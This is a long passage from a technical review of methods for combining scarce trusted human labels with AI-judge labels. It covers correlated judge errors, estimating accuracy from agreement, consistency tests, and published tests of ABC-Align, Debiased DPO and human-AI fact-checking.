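Here e₁ is the variation between items in what the developer wants to measure, e₂ is the part of that variation that the AI guesses and a comparison can predict together, and e₃ is the part that the AI guesses can predict alone. Suppose e₁ is 1, e₂ is 0.7 and e₃ is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, so the developer should buy some comparisons if a true label costs more than 2.5 times as much as a comparison.

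In a test on 5,512 online requests with human ratings of politeness, PCAL gave clearly narrower intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and the intervals still contained the full-data value about as often as they should. But Dong and colleagues calculated the comparisons from the human scores instead of asking raters to make them, in line with their theory's assumption that a comparison is always consistent with the true label. A contract rater who overlooks a missing warning would break that assumption. The test also relied on a pilot of 1,000 requests, whose labels did not count towards the budget or enter the final estimate. The medicines developer has 200 pharmacist labels in total, too few for such a pilot.

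The developer already has 1,000 contract labels, and prediction-powered inference can use them in the same way as the AI judge's labels, with the pharmacists' labels as the standard. Dorner and colleagues note that their limits apply to crowd workers as well as to language models. If contract raters agree with pharmacists less often than the medicines model gives acceptable answers, adding contract labels, however many, can help no more than doubling the number of pharmacists' labels would.

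### A check on 100 labels

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how researchers use a small human sample to justify a large set of AI labels, although it did not combine human and AI labels in training. Dassen and colleagues looked for signals inside a language model that reveal when it is citing a source that does not support its claim. To identify unsupported citations, they had an AI judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the citations in reports by two smaller models. Two people then assessed a random sample of 100 of its judgments, 50 for each model. Average kappa was 0.71 between the two assessors and 0.68 between the judge and the human labels. The researchers concluded that the judge was a reliable proxy for human judgment.

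Much of this is good practice, including the random sample, the two assessors and the narrow question given to the judge. Dassen and colleagues also ran the judge at several temperature settings, which control how random its output is, and its labels changed by less than 1.5 percent. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its labels could still be wrong.

The sample is too small for the comparison between 0.71 and 0.68 to mean much. If the sample had the same mix of citations as the full dataset, the margin of error on the judge's kappa of 0.68 would be about 0.17, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.85. For the larger model (8 billion parameters), the judge's kappa was 0.64 on 50 citations, with a margin of about 0.28.

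The judge labelled 107 of that model's 572 citations as hallucinated, so a random 50 would include only about nine of them. A kappa of 0.64 would then mean the judge and the assessors disagreed on about 11 percent of citations, or roughly 63 of the 572. If the judge wrongly called half of those hallucinated, about 30 of the 107 would be sound by the assessors' standard. Dassen and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on these labels, so a detector could score well partly by predicting the judge's mistakes.

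A stratified sample would have made better use of the assessors' time. With the same 100 labels, they could have checked 25 citations that the judge marked as hallucinated and 25 that it marked as correct for each model. If 80 percent of the citations marked as hallucinated really were, the margin of error on that figure for the larger model would have been about 16 percentage points instead of 26.

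## What can be checked with no trusted labels at all?

A developer who cannot afford pharmacists may have only contract raters and a few AI judges, with no trusted labels to check them against. The developer can still estimate each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree, if the sources err independently. Other methods rank models using a judge of unknown accuracy, or test whether a judge contradicts itself.

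### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Medical and veterinary researchers often face this problem, because some infections have no perfect test against which to check the others. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests by giving both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which uses their method, gives the chance that both tests are positive:

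P(both positive) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the population with the disease, Se (sensitivity) is the share of infected animals that test positive, and Sp (specificity) is the share of healthy animals that test negative. Similar formulas give the chances that only the first test is positive and that only the second is. Two populations therefore give six observed frequencies, enough to solve for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates.

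For the medicines model, the two tests could be the AI judge and the contract raters, and the disease could be an unacceptable answer. The two populations could be questions about common drugs and questions about rare drugs. But the method assumes each test is equally accurate in both populations, and the judge and the raters probably make more mistakes on rare drugs.

Dawid and Skene published a related method for groups of raters in 1979. It treats the right label of each item as unknown and estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table showing, for each possible right label, how often the rater gives each label. The method uses its current estimates of the raters' accuracy to work out each item's probable label, uses those labels to update the estimates, and repeats. Researchers now apply it to AI judges.

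Both methods assume that the sources' errors are independent given the true label. If an answer is unacceptable, knowing that the judge accepted it must not change the chance that a contract rater also accepted it.

### The three-rater case

The arithmetic is easiest with three sources that label yes/no items, half of which are truly "yes", when each source is as likely to be wrong on a "yes" as on a "no". For any two sources, let

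c = 2 × (agreement rate) − 1

so that c is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. If their errors are independent and they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then c = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Suppose a human is right 80 percent of the time, judge A 90 percent and judge B 85 percent. Their values of 2p − 1 are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives:

| Pair | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
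| Human and judge A | 74% | 0.48 |
| Human and judge B | 71% | 0.42 |
| Judge A and judge B | 78% | 0.56 |

The developer sees only this table. Multiplying the human's two values of c and dividing by the judges' value cancels out the judges' accuracy:

(2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36

For the human, 2p − 1 is 0.6, so the human is right 80 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 90 percent for judge A and 85 percent for judge B, all without using any correct labels.

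Agreement rates alone do not show whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong. On binary labels, three sources that were right 20, 10 and 15 percent of the time would agree with one another exactly as often as three that were right 80, 90 and 85 percent of the time. The developer therefore has to assume that the sources are mostly better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's method to AI judges, resolves the ambiguity by matching the estimated labels to majority votes.

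### When the judges share mistakes

Now suppose the two judges are as accurate as before but tend to be wrong on the same items. They are both wrong on 6.25 percent of items instead of 1.5 percent, so they agree on 87.5 percent and their c rises to 0.75. The human's mistakes are still independent of theirs, so the other two values of c do not change. The formula now gives:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
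|---|---|---|
| Human | 80% | 76% |
| Judge A | 90% | 96% |
| Judge B | 85% | 91% |

The formula treats the judges' shared mistakes as evidence that both are accurate, and it underestimates the human's accuracy because the human doesn't share those mistakes. A weighting built on these estimates would give the human too little weight. The effect is largest when both judges disagree with the human. The estimated accuracies imply that the judges are right in almost 99 percent of those cases, but they are actually right in about 76 percent. If the developer sided with the judges, they would overrule a correct human label nearly one time in four.

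More labels from the same three sources would not reveal the problem, because every combination of verdicts occurs exactly as often as it would if the sources made independent mistakes and were right 76, 96 and 91 percent of the time.

A fourth source allows a partial check, because four sources have six agreement rates and only four accuracies to explain them. If errors are independent, the c of sources 1 and 2 times the c of sources 3 and 4 should equal the c of 1 and 3 times the c of 2 and 4. This equality usually fails when two judges share mistakes, but it still holds when nearly every source shares the same misunderstanding. Suppose the contract raters and the AI judges all assess an answer roughly as a sensible layperson would, and the layperson's verdict is right 85 percent of the time. A contract rater who matches that verdict 95 percent of the time gets an estimated accuracy of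 95 percent, although the rater is really right on about 82 percent of answers. A pharmacist who is always right gets an estimate of 85 percent. The fourth-source check would not reveal these errors, because the layperson's verdict fully explains the pattern of agreement.

Independence often fails for medical tests too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons: tests may measure the same thing in the body, and all tests may work better when the disease is severe. Similarly, judges may have learned from similar text, and some items are harder for everyone. Suppose judges A and B are always right on the easy half of the items, and are right on 80 and 70 percent of the hard half. Overall, they are right 90 and 85 percent of the time. Even if they share no misconceptions and their errors within the hard half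 are independent, they are both wrong on 3 percent of all items, twice as many as if their errors were independent across all items.

Statisticians have models that allow for dependence between tests, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes one for AI judges. But the analyst needs to know which sources depend on one another, ideally from knowing how they work, and few developers know that about commercial language models.

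### How often models make the same mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how hundreds of models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Pairs of models shared more mistakes if they came from the same company, or if both were accurate, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. On that test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single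 model scored 90.5 percent.

These figures do not show how often two models are wrong on the same item, which is what matters for yes/no verdicts, since two wrong verdicts are always identical. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

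effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in 1,000. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time.

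A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been about 94 percent accurate, but the real panel's was 72 percent accurate. Kohli also tested whether more sophisticated ways of combining the votes would narrow gaps like this one. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting narrowed them by at most 11 percent, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct labels. Differences in difficulty between items explained only a small part of the gap.

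Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are answers that differ from a narrow majority's. On the same measure, though, human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models.

More capable judges still tend to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a similarity measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among recent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, picked the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By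 the formula above, the three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

With that correlation, the three-rater calculation goes wrong in a realistic case. If two judges are each right 92 percent of the time, and a human whose mistakes are independent of theirs is right 80 percent of the time, the calculation gives 97 percent for each judge and 77 percent for the human. The developer would then believe that the judges make fewer than half as many mistakes as they actually do.

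Choosing judges of different strength reduces the correlation between their errors more than choosing judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between leading models from the same company, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model, which anyone can download. A developer who wants to estimate accuracy from agreement could therefore include some weaker judges. These judges would add errors of their own, but the estimates would be less distorted.

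### Mistakes that no judge catches

Judges can also share a bias. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models, and checking the last five took an estimated 200 hours. Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback, which Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. All 14 judges missed the same 26 percent of the invalid feedback.

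A judge with those rates is still right about 91 percent of the time, because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. The items that all 14 judges missed are a worse problem for anyone without trusted labels, because a method based on agreement will mark them as valid with high confidence.

As one remedy, Jain and colleagues propose a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This raised the share of invalid feedback caught from 19 percent under majority voting to 31 percent. It also reduced the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback from 4.8 percentage points to 2.8. But they needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and no threshold can catch an item that every judge accepts. Letting a single judge veto would catch at most 74 percent of the invalid feedback. It could also reject up to 42 percent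 of the valid feedback, because all 14 judges accepted only 58 percent of it.

The more accurate remedy is a regression that estimates each judge's leniency. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, a judge should accept a share

g × (share of valid feedback accepted) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid feedback accepted)

With 14 writers and 14 judges, there are 196 observed acceptance rates and only 42 unknowns. Yet without human labels the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than majority voting, because very different values of the unknowns fit the observed rates equally well. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of one model's feedback and 94 percent of another's. The judge could be perfect, in which case 95 and 94 percent of the feedback is valid. Or it could accept 95 percent of valid feedback and 90 percent of invalid feedback, in which case 100 and 80 percent is valid. Adding judges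 or writers does not remove this ambiguity.

Human labels for one model's feedback were enough to match the best voting rule, and labels for five models reduced the largest error to 1.2 points on the sixth. So this remedy also anchors AI labels with a small trusted sample, and it assumes that each judge is equally lenient towards every model. The study covers a single task and uses judges from 2025 and earlier. Newer judges may well catch more, but a developer would need some labelled failures to check.

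### Ranking models with an unknown judge

The first model is better in both readings of the 95 and 94 percent, so the developer can tell which model to prefer but not how good either one is. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove that this holds for any verdict with two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable, if the judge is better than chance and constant, meaning that its error rates are the same for every model it judges.

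Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of acceptable answers and 30 percent of unacceptable ones. If 80 percent of model A's answers are acceptable and 70 percent of model B's are, the judge will accept 78 percent of A's answers and 72 percent of B's. This ranks the models correctly, and the developer doesn't need to know the judge's 90 and 30 percent acceptance rates. If the judges are also among the models being ranked and may favour themselves, the ranking can still be recovered, but only with at least two judges and four models.

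When testing an adaptive weighting, the assumption most likely to fail is that the judge's error rates are the same for every model, because a judge tends to favour a model trained on its own labels. If B is such a model and the judge accepts 60 percent of its unacceptable answers instead of 30, the judge will accept 81 percent of B's answers overall and rank B first. Even without such training, all nine judges tested by Goel and colleagues gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after accounting for the models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

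With three or more levels, constancy is no longer enough. Vossler and colleagues prove that some rankings are then impossible to recover, however many judges and items there are. Here is an example with scores from 1 to 3:

| | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 | True average if the judge is perfect | True average if the judge gives half of all true 2s a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 40% | 15% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
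| Model B | 50% | 20% | 30% | 1.8 | 2.0 |

These same scores could come from a perfect judge, in which case model B is better, or from a judge that is harsh on middling answers, in which case model A is better. The word "simplex" in the paper's subtitle refers to the geometry behind the proof. With two levels of answer quality, every model is a point on a line between the judge's typical scores for bad and good answers, and the order along the line is the true order. With three levels, the models are points inside a triangle whose corners are unknown, and moving the corners can change the order.

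Some rankings still stay the same under any plausible choice of corners. Vossler and colleagues suggest identifying these rankings by recalculating them under different assumptions about the judge, which they did on five benchmarks. When they allowed the judge's behaviour to vary widely between models, the rankings on three benchmarks barely changed (their correlation with the original was above 0.95). The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.

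The method also produces ranges that should contain a model's true rank 95 percent of the time. They did so 74 percent of the time on Omni-MATH and between 89 and 100 percent on the other benchmarks. Ordinary ranges, which treat the judges' scores as correct, contained the true rank only 37 to 73 percent of the time on four of the five benchmarks. The method therefore reflects the uncertainty better but still sometimes understates it, and detecting this required reference scores.

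### Tests of consistency

A developer can also check whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. A judge that prefers answer A to answer B should still do so when B is shown first, and if it also prefers B to C, it should prefer A to C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test built on these two requirements. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question, and may call a tie.

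SAGE has two measures. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs for which the judge's two verdicts conflict. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so the answers are closer in quality, as they are when a developer trains a model on its own samples. Lower scores are better:

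| | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 general-purpose models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, but it still gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the hard pairs (an IPI of 0.25). That is 3.75 conflicting pairs out of 15, and each needs at least one change to make the ranking consistent. These conflicts therefore account for most of the 4.08 changes needed, and circular preferences among three or more answers add little.

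The human figures come from 20 graduate-level annotators and a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues present them as evidence that human labels are a fragile gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that no one could remember an earlier choice, whereas each AI judge was compared only with itself. Two annotators with different tastes would count as unstable even if each were perfectly consistent. Because the human figures measure disagreement between people as well as inconsistency, they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more consistent than a person.

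A bad score is evidence against a judge. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, the judge must have made at least as many wrong verdicts as the number of changes needed to make its verdicts consistent with a ranking. Under that assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on at least 4.08 of every 30 hard verdicts, or about 14 percent. A judge that always picks the first answer would have an IPI of 1 and fail the check.

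A good score proves much less, because 14 percent is only a minimum. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would score zero on both measures, because it gives the same verdict in either order and never contradicts its own ranking by length. A judge that ranked every set of answers exactly backwards would also score zero on both.

Feng and colleagues found that consistency correlated with accuracy. Across the 13 models, the correlation between SAGE scores and error rates on two benchmarks with trusted labels was between 0.79 and 0.89. These models range from small to very capable, and the capable ones tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether SAGE can separate two judges of similar ability, or whether consistency would still track accuracy once developers started choosing judges for it. For example, having a judge write down its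 criteria for each question before comparing any answers reduced its IPI by 16 percent, but fixed criteria would make verdicts steadier even if the criteria were wrong.

Weighting each source in proportion to its consistency would therefore give the judge that always picks the longer answer more weight than any model or person in the table. SAGE is better suited to eliminating judges than to weighting them. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run costs less than seven dollars, so the medicines developer could use it to drop the least stable judges before paying a pharmacist to check the others.

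## How have existing combinations been tested, and against what?

ABC-Align and Debiased DPO both beat simpler ways of combining human and AI labels in their published tests. But most of those tests used software in place of people at some stage, and in most of them the AI labels did not come from an AI judge. The table lists what Frankel and colleagues used to test ABC-Align and what Xia and colleagues used to test Debiased DPO:

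| Experiment | Source of the "human" labels | Source of the AI labels | What scored the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Align, synthetic | A formula plus noise | A slightly different formula | The original formula |
| ABC-Align, Skywork | People and models | Mostly random flips of the "human" labels | Held-out Skywork labels |
| ABC-Align, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Random flips of the "human" labels | Held-out UltraFeedback labels |
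| ABC-Align, GSM8K | A check against known answers | A reward model | A check against known answers |
| Debiased DPO, film reviews | gpt-4o-mini | Random flips of the "human" labels | A sentiment classifier |
| Debiased DPO, summaries and dialogue | People | Random flips of the "human" labels | gpt-4o-mini |

### Who supplied the "human" labels

Frankel and colleagues describe the reference labels in their preference datasets as human without saying who made them, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. It scored several answers to each prompt, and the version of the dataset used in this experiment converts those scores into preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether ABC-Align can recover GPT-4's preferences from a damaged copy of them. If GPT-4 gives long answers higher scores, a model that learns to do the same will perform well on this test.

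The Skywork dataset pools several public collections. People rated the answers in one of them, HelpSteer2, but most of the pairs come from collections in which language models wrote the answers and a reward model ranked them. A high score on Skywork therefore shows agreement with a mix of human and machine preferences.

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so a program can check whether a model got each one right. The answers are a much firmer reference, but they measure correctness, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The scarcity of human labels is also artificial, because a developer who has the answers can check every problem at almost no cost.

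### Results with simulated judges

In the synthetic experiment, each answer has 20 numerical features, and its true score is a weighted sum of them. Simulated people choose between two answers by their true scores plus a little noise. The simulated judge uses slightly different weights. Each method learned from 50 human-labelled pairs and 5,000 AI-labelled ones, and Frankel and colleagues averaged the results over 25 trials. When the judge was accurate, ABC-Align did nearly as well as training on the AI labels alone, and better than PP-SSL or training on the human labels alone. ABC-Align's accuracy fell gradually as the judge got worse.

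The researchers defined the reference themselves, so it is beyond dispute. They could also calculate the ideal weights, and the learned weights moved towards them. But they never tested a very inaccurate judge. By the published settings, even the most biased version would rank only about 7 percent of pairs wrongly, while the simulated people would mislabel about 2.5 percent. In the medicines example, the AI judge and the contract raters disagree on 20 percent.

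For the Skywork experiment, Frankel and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight language model from Meta, and trained only a final layer that turns its internal state into a score. They set aside 2,000 pairs for testing and kept the reference labels on 1, 5 or 10 percent of the rest. To imitate an AI judge on the remaining pairs, they flipped 5, 10 or 20 percent of the reference labels at random. ABC-Align scored highest in all nine combinations. In the hardest combination, with about 780 reference labels and 20 percent of the simulated AI labels flipped, it matched 77 percent of the held-out labels, compared with 70 percent for PP-SSL and 64 percent for training on the reference labels alone.

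Frankel and colleagues designed ABC-Align for persistent errors, such as those of a judge that always prefers the longer answer, but most of their experiments with language models test it on randomly flipped labels. Random flips are much easier to deal with than a real judge's mistakes, because a reward model can still learn the right ranking if it has enough labels. More labels from a judge that always prefers the longer answer will not correct that preference.

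The Skywork results are also inconsistent. In a separate comparison with five times as many reference labels and half as many flips, ABC-Align scored only about 68 percent, nine points lower than in the hardest setting. More labels and a better judge should have raised the score. The two comparisons may have used different training settings, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. The gap is larger than ABC-Align's lead over PP-SSL in either comparison.

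That separate comparison also tested whether the weighting needs to adapt. Frankel and colleagues tried a range of fixed weights. The best, with about 20 percent on the human labels and 80 percent on the AI labels, scored around 69 percent, and the adaptive rule scored about 68. Adapting the weights therefore brought no gain over the best fixed choice, although it did save the developer from searching for that choice, which would need trusted labels. PP-SSL's adaptive rule did worse, at about 64 percent compared with 67 for its best fixed weight.

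The UltraFeedback experiment used DPO to train all the parameters of Llama 3.2 3B, with 10 percent of the AI labels flipped. With 5 percent of the reference labels, ABC-Align matched 72 percent of the held-out labels, PP-SSL matched 69 percent, and training on the reference labels alone matched 64 percent. With 30 percent of the reference labels, the figures were 75, 72 and 68 percent.

The GSM8K experiment used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. A program checked answers to 5, 10 or 30 percent of the problems, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. ABC-Align's accuracy on new problems rose from 72.1 percent with the fewest checked problems to 75.2 percent with the most, and PP-SSL's was 1.5 to 2 points lower. If the experiment used GSM8K's standard 1,319 test problems, each score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so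 chance could explain some of ABC-Align's lead.

### Results with real judges

Frankel and colleagues also ran a Skywork test in which other reward models, most of them small, supplied the AI labels. The mistakes of these judges were not random. The Llama judge's, for example, clustered on features of style such as length and formatting. With reference labels on 5 percent of the pairs, the methods matched these shares of the held-out labels:

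| Judge | Judge's own agreement | Reference labels only | Pooled labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained final layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that ABC-Align can cope with realistic errors, since it did better than the other methods with every judge. But the Llama judge alone agreed with 82 percent of the held-out labels, six points more than the reward model that ABC-Align trained with its help. A developer who had this judge could have used it as the reward model. ABC-Align also did better with the Qwen judge than with the more accurate Llama judge. Either a judge's agreement with the labels is a poor guide to how useful it is for training, or the scores vary by a few points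 from one training run to the next.

The bottom row is stranger, because ABC-Align scored 71 percent with labels from a judge that is no better than chance. The judge is a reward model with an untrained final layer, and it agrees with the reference labels half the time. The reference labels alone achieved 66 percent. Frankel and colleagues explain that the weights shift back towards the human labels when the judge is poor. That would account for a score of 66 percent, which PP-SSL got, but not for 71.

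The choice of test pairs probably doesn't explain the gain, because with 2,000 pairs the margin of error on the difference is at most about 3 points. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out, because the paper doesn't report how much the results in this table varied across repeated runs.

Another possibility is that the judge's labels helped by reducing overfitting. The final layer has about 3,000 parameters and was trained on about 3,900 reference labels, so it could easily have fitted accidental features of those pairs. If the untrained judge gave both answers similar scores, its verdicts would have been close to 50–50, and training on them would have pulled the final layer's scores for the two answers closer together. This can prevent overfitting even though the labels contain no information about preferences. The base step size, which was the same for all methods, may also have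 suited ABC-Align better than the others. Access to the extra answers is a less likely explanation, because PP-SSL used the same answers and gained nothing.

The researchers could test the overfitting explanation by replacing the judge with a constant 50–50 label, or by giving the model trained on reference labels a standard protection against overfitting. If that model then reached 71 percent, the table would overstate how much the better judges contributed. For instance, the Llama judge's labels would have added five points instead of ten.

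### Votes from outside the training data

All the preference results so far measure agreement with held-out labels from the same dataset. Frankel and colleagues also tested their Skywork reward models trained with 5 percent of the reference labels and 10 percent flips on two outside benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE. ABC-Align led PP-SSL by 2.2 to 3.9 points on the four measures they reported.

PPE's human-preference measure is especially useful because its votes come from people who did not label the training data. They were visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. ABC-Align's reward model agreed with 65.0 percent of these votes, PP-SSL's with 62.3 percent, and the one trained only on reference labels with 56.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is evidence that ABC-Align's advantage extends to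 the preferences of people other than the labelers.

The votes are also an imperfect reference, because visitors may well prefer a fluent but false answer. PPE's mathematics measure partly addresses this by testing whether a reward model can pick a correct solution from several attempts. ABC-Align led there too, with 61.3 percent to PP-SSL's 58.9. But the AI labels used to train all these reward models were still random flips, so neither measure shows how well ABC-Align would transfer after training with a biased judge.

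### Debiased DPO's tests

Xia and colleagues simulated an AI judge by flipping 40 percent of the labels in each dataset at random. They then restored the original labels on a random 20 percent of the pairs to represent human feedback. They compared Debiased DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixed labels and, as an ideal, with DPO trained on the full set of original labels.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A small model wrote pairs of continuations, and gpt-4o-mini's choice of the better one served as the "human" label. After training, a sentiment classifier scored new continuations for 5,000 prompts. Debiased DPO's output was more positive than the starting model's on 93.3 percent of prompts, compared with 83.9 percent for ordinary DPO and 96.1 percent for the ideal. It closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary DPO and the ideal. Different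 models supplied the labels and the scores, so the gain is not simply the result of using the same model for both. But no person took part at either stage, and positive tone is easier to score than accuracy or good advice.

Xia and colleagues tested Debiased DPO on summaries of forum posts and on single-turn dialogue. They used the original human labels, but gpt-4o-mini judged the trained models' output. On summaries, it preferred Debiased DPO to ordinary DPO at both randomness settings tested. For their other method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization, language models also supplied the "human" labels, because training kept generating new answers that no person had rated.

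The Debiased DPO results are less informative than they look because the restored labels belong to a random sample of the same pairs. The human-labelled and AI-labelled answers therefore come from the same model, and every density ratio is exactly one. This left no difference between the two sets of answers for the density-ratio weighting to correct, and that weighting is what distinguishes Debiased DPO from simpler corrections.

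The comparison also leaves out a model trained only on the 20 percent of pairs with restored labels, which might have done as well or better. Suppose people prefer the first answer half the time, and a developer wants to estimate that share from 20 true labels and 80 labels with 40 percent flips. An estimate from the 20 true labels alone has a variance of 0.25/20, or 0.0125. The fully corrected estimate has a variance of 0.25/80 + 0.40/20, or about 0.023, nearly twice as much. The flipped labels are so noisy that correcting them in full is worse than ignoring them. Training a language model is more complicated than estimating a share, but the calculation shows why the missing comparison is important.

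### Fact-checking by people and AI

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used real people and a real AI judge to test ways of combining human and AI verdicts on whether a sentence is factually accurate. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. To create a separate set of reference labels, three raters with special training in fact-checking labelled each sentence, and the majority verdict became the reference.

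The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and reasoned to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors, and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the judge's confidence. The human verdicts came from 475 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, who did their own research. Each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings on average.

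The researchers then used routing. They kept the AI verdict when its confidence was above 62 percent and otherwise took the majority vote of the participants, which sent 280 sentences to people. In a later round, participants also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. The accuracy figures were:

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
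|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing to people without help | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Routing to people with the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Routing worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the hard sentences. The gain from routing to people without help was statistically significant (p = 0.012) but was only about 30 sentences. It is also probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. They acknowledge this and report that routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74 percent.

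The gain from showing evidence is less certain. In an experiment with ten separate groups, one worked without help and the other nine each saw a different form of AI assistance. On the 280 sentences, individual participants who saw the search results and quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for those without help (p = 0.023). None of the other eight forms of assistance significantly changed overall accuracy. If no form had any effect and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would still appear about 19 percent of the time.

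The 84.5 percent in the table comes from a follow-up open to previous participants, so practice may explain some of it. In another round, after participants had gained more experience, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent across all the sentences. Routing still beat the AI alone, with 90.3 percent, but showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

### What happens when people see the AI's verdict

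Showing participants the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence helped them when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. On sentences the AI judged correctly, their accuracy was 86 percent, compared with 71.3 percent without help. On those it judged wrongly, accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to about 45 percent, as calculated from the published figures. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues call this over-reliance. It happened even though they warned participants that the AI could be wrong, and a bonus for accurate work did not reduce it. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance. The more experienced participants were less accurate overall with the full set of reasoning, verdict and confidence than with no help.

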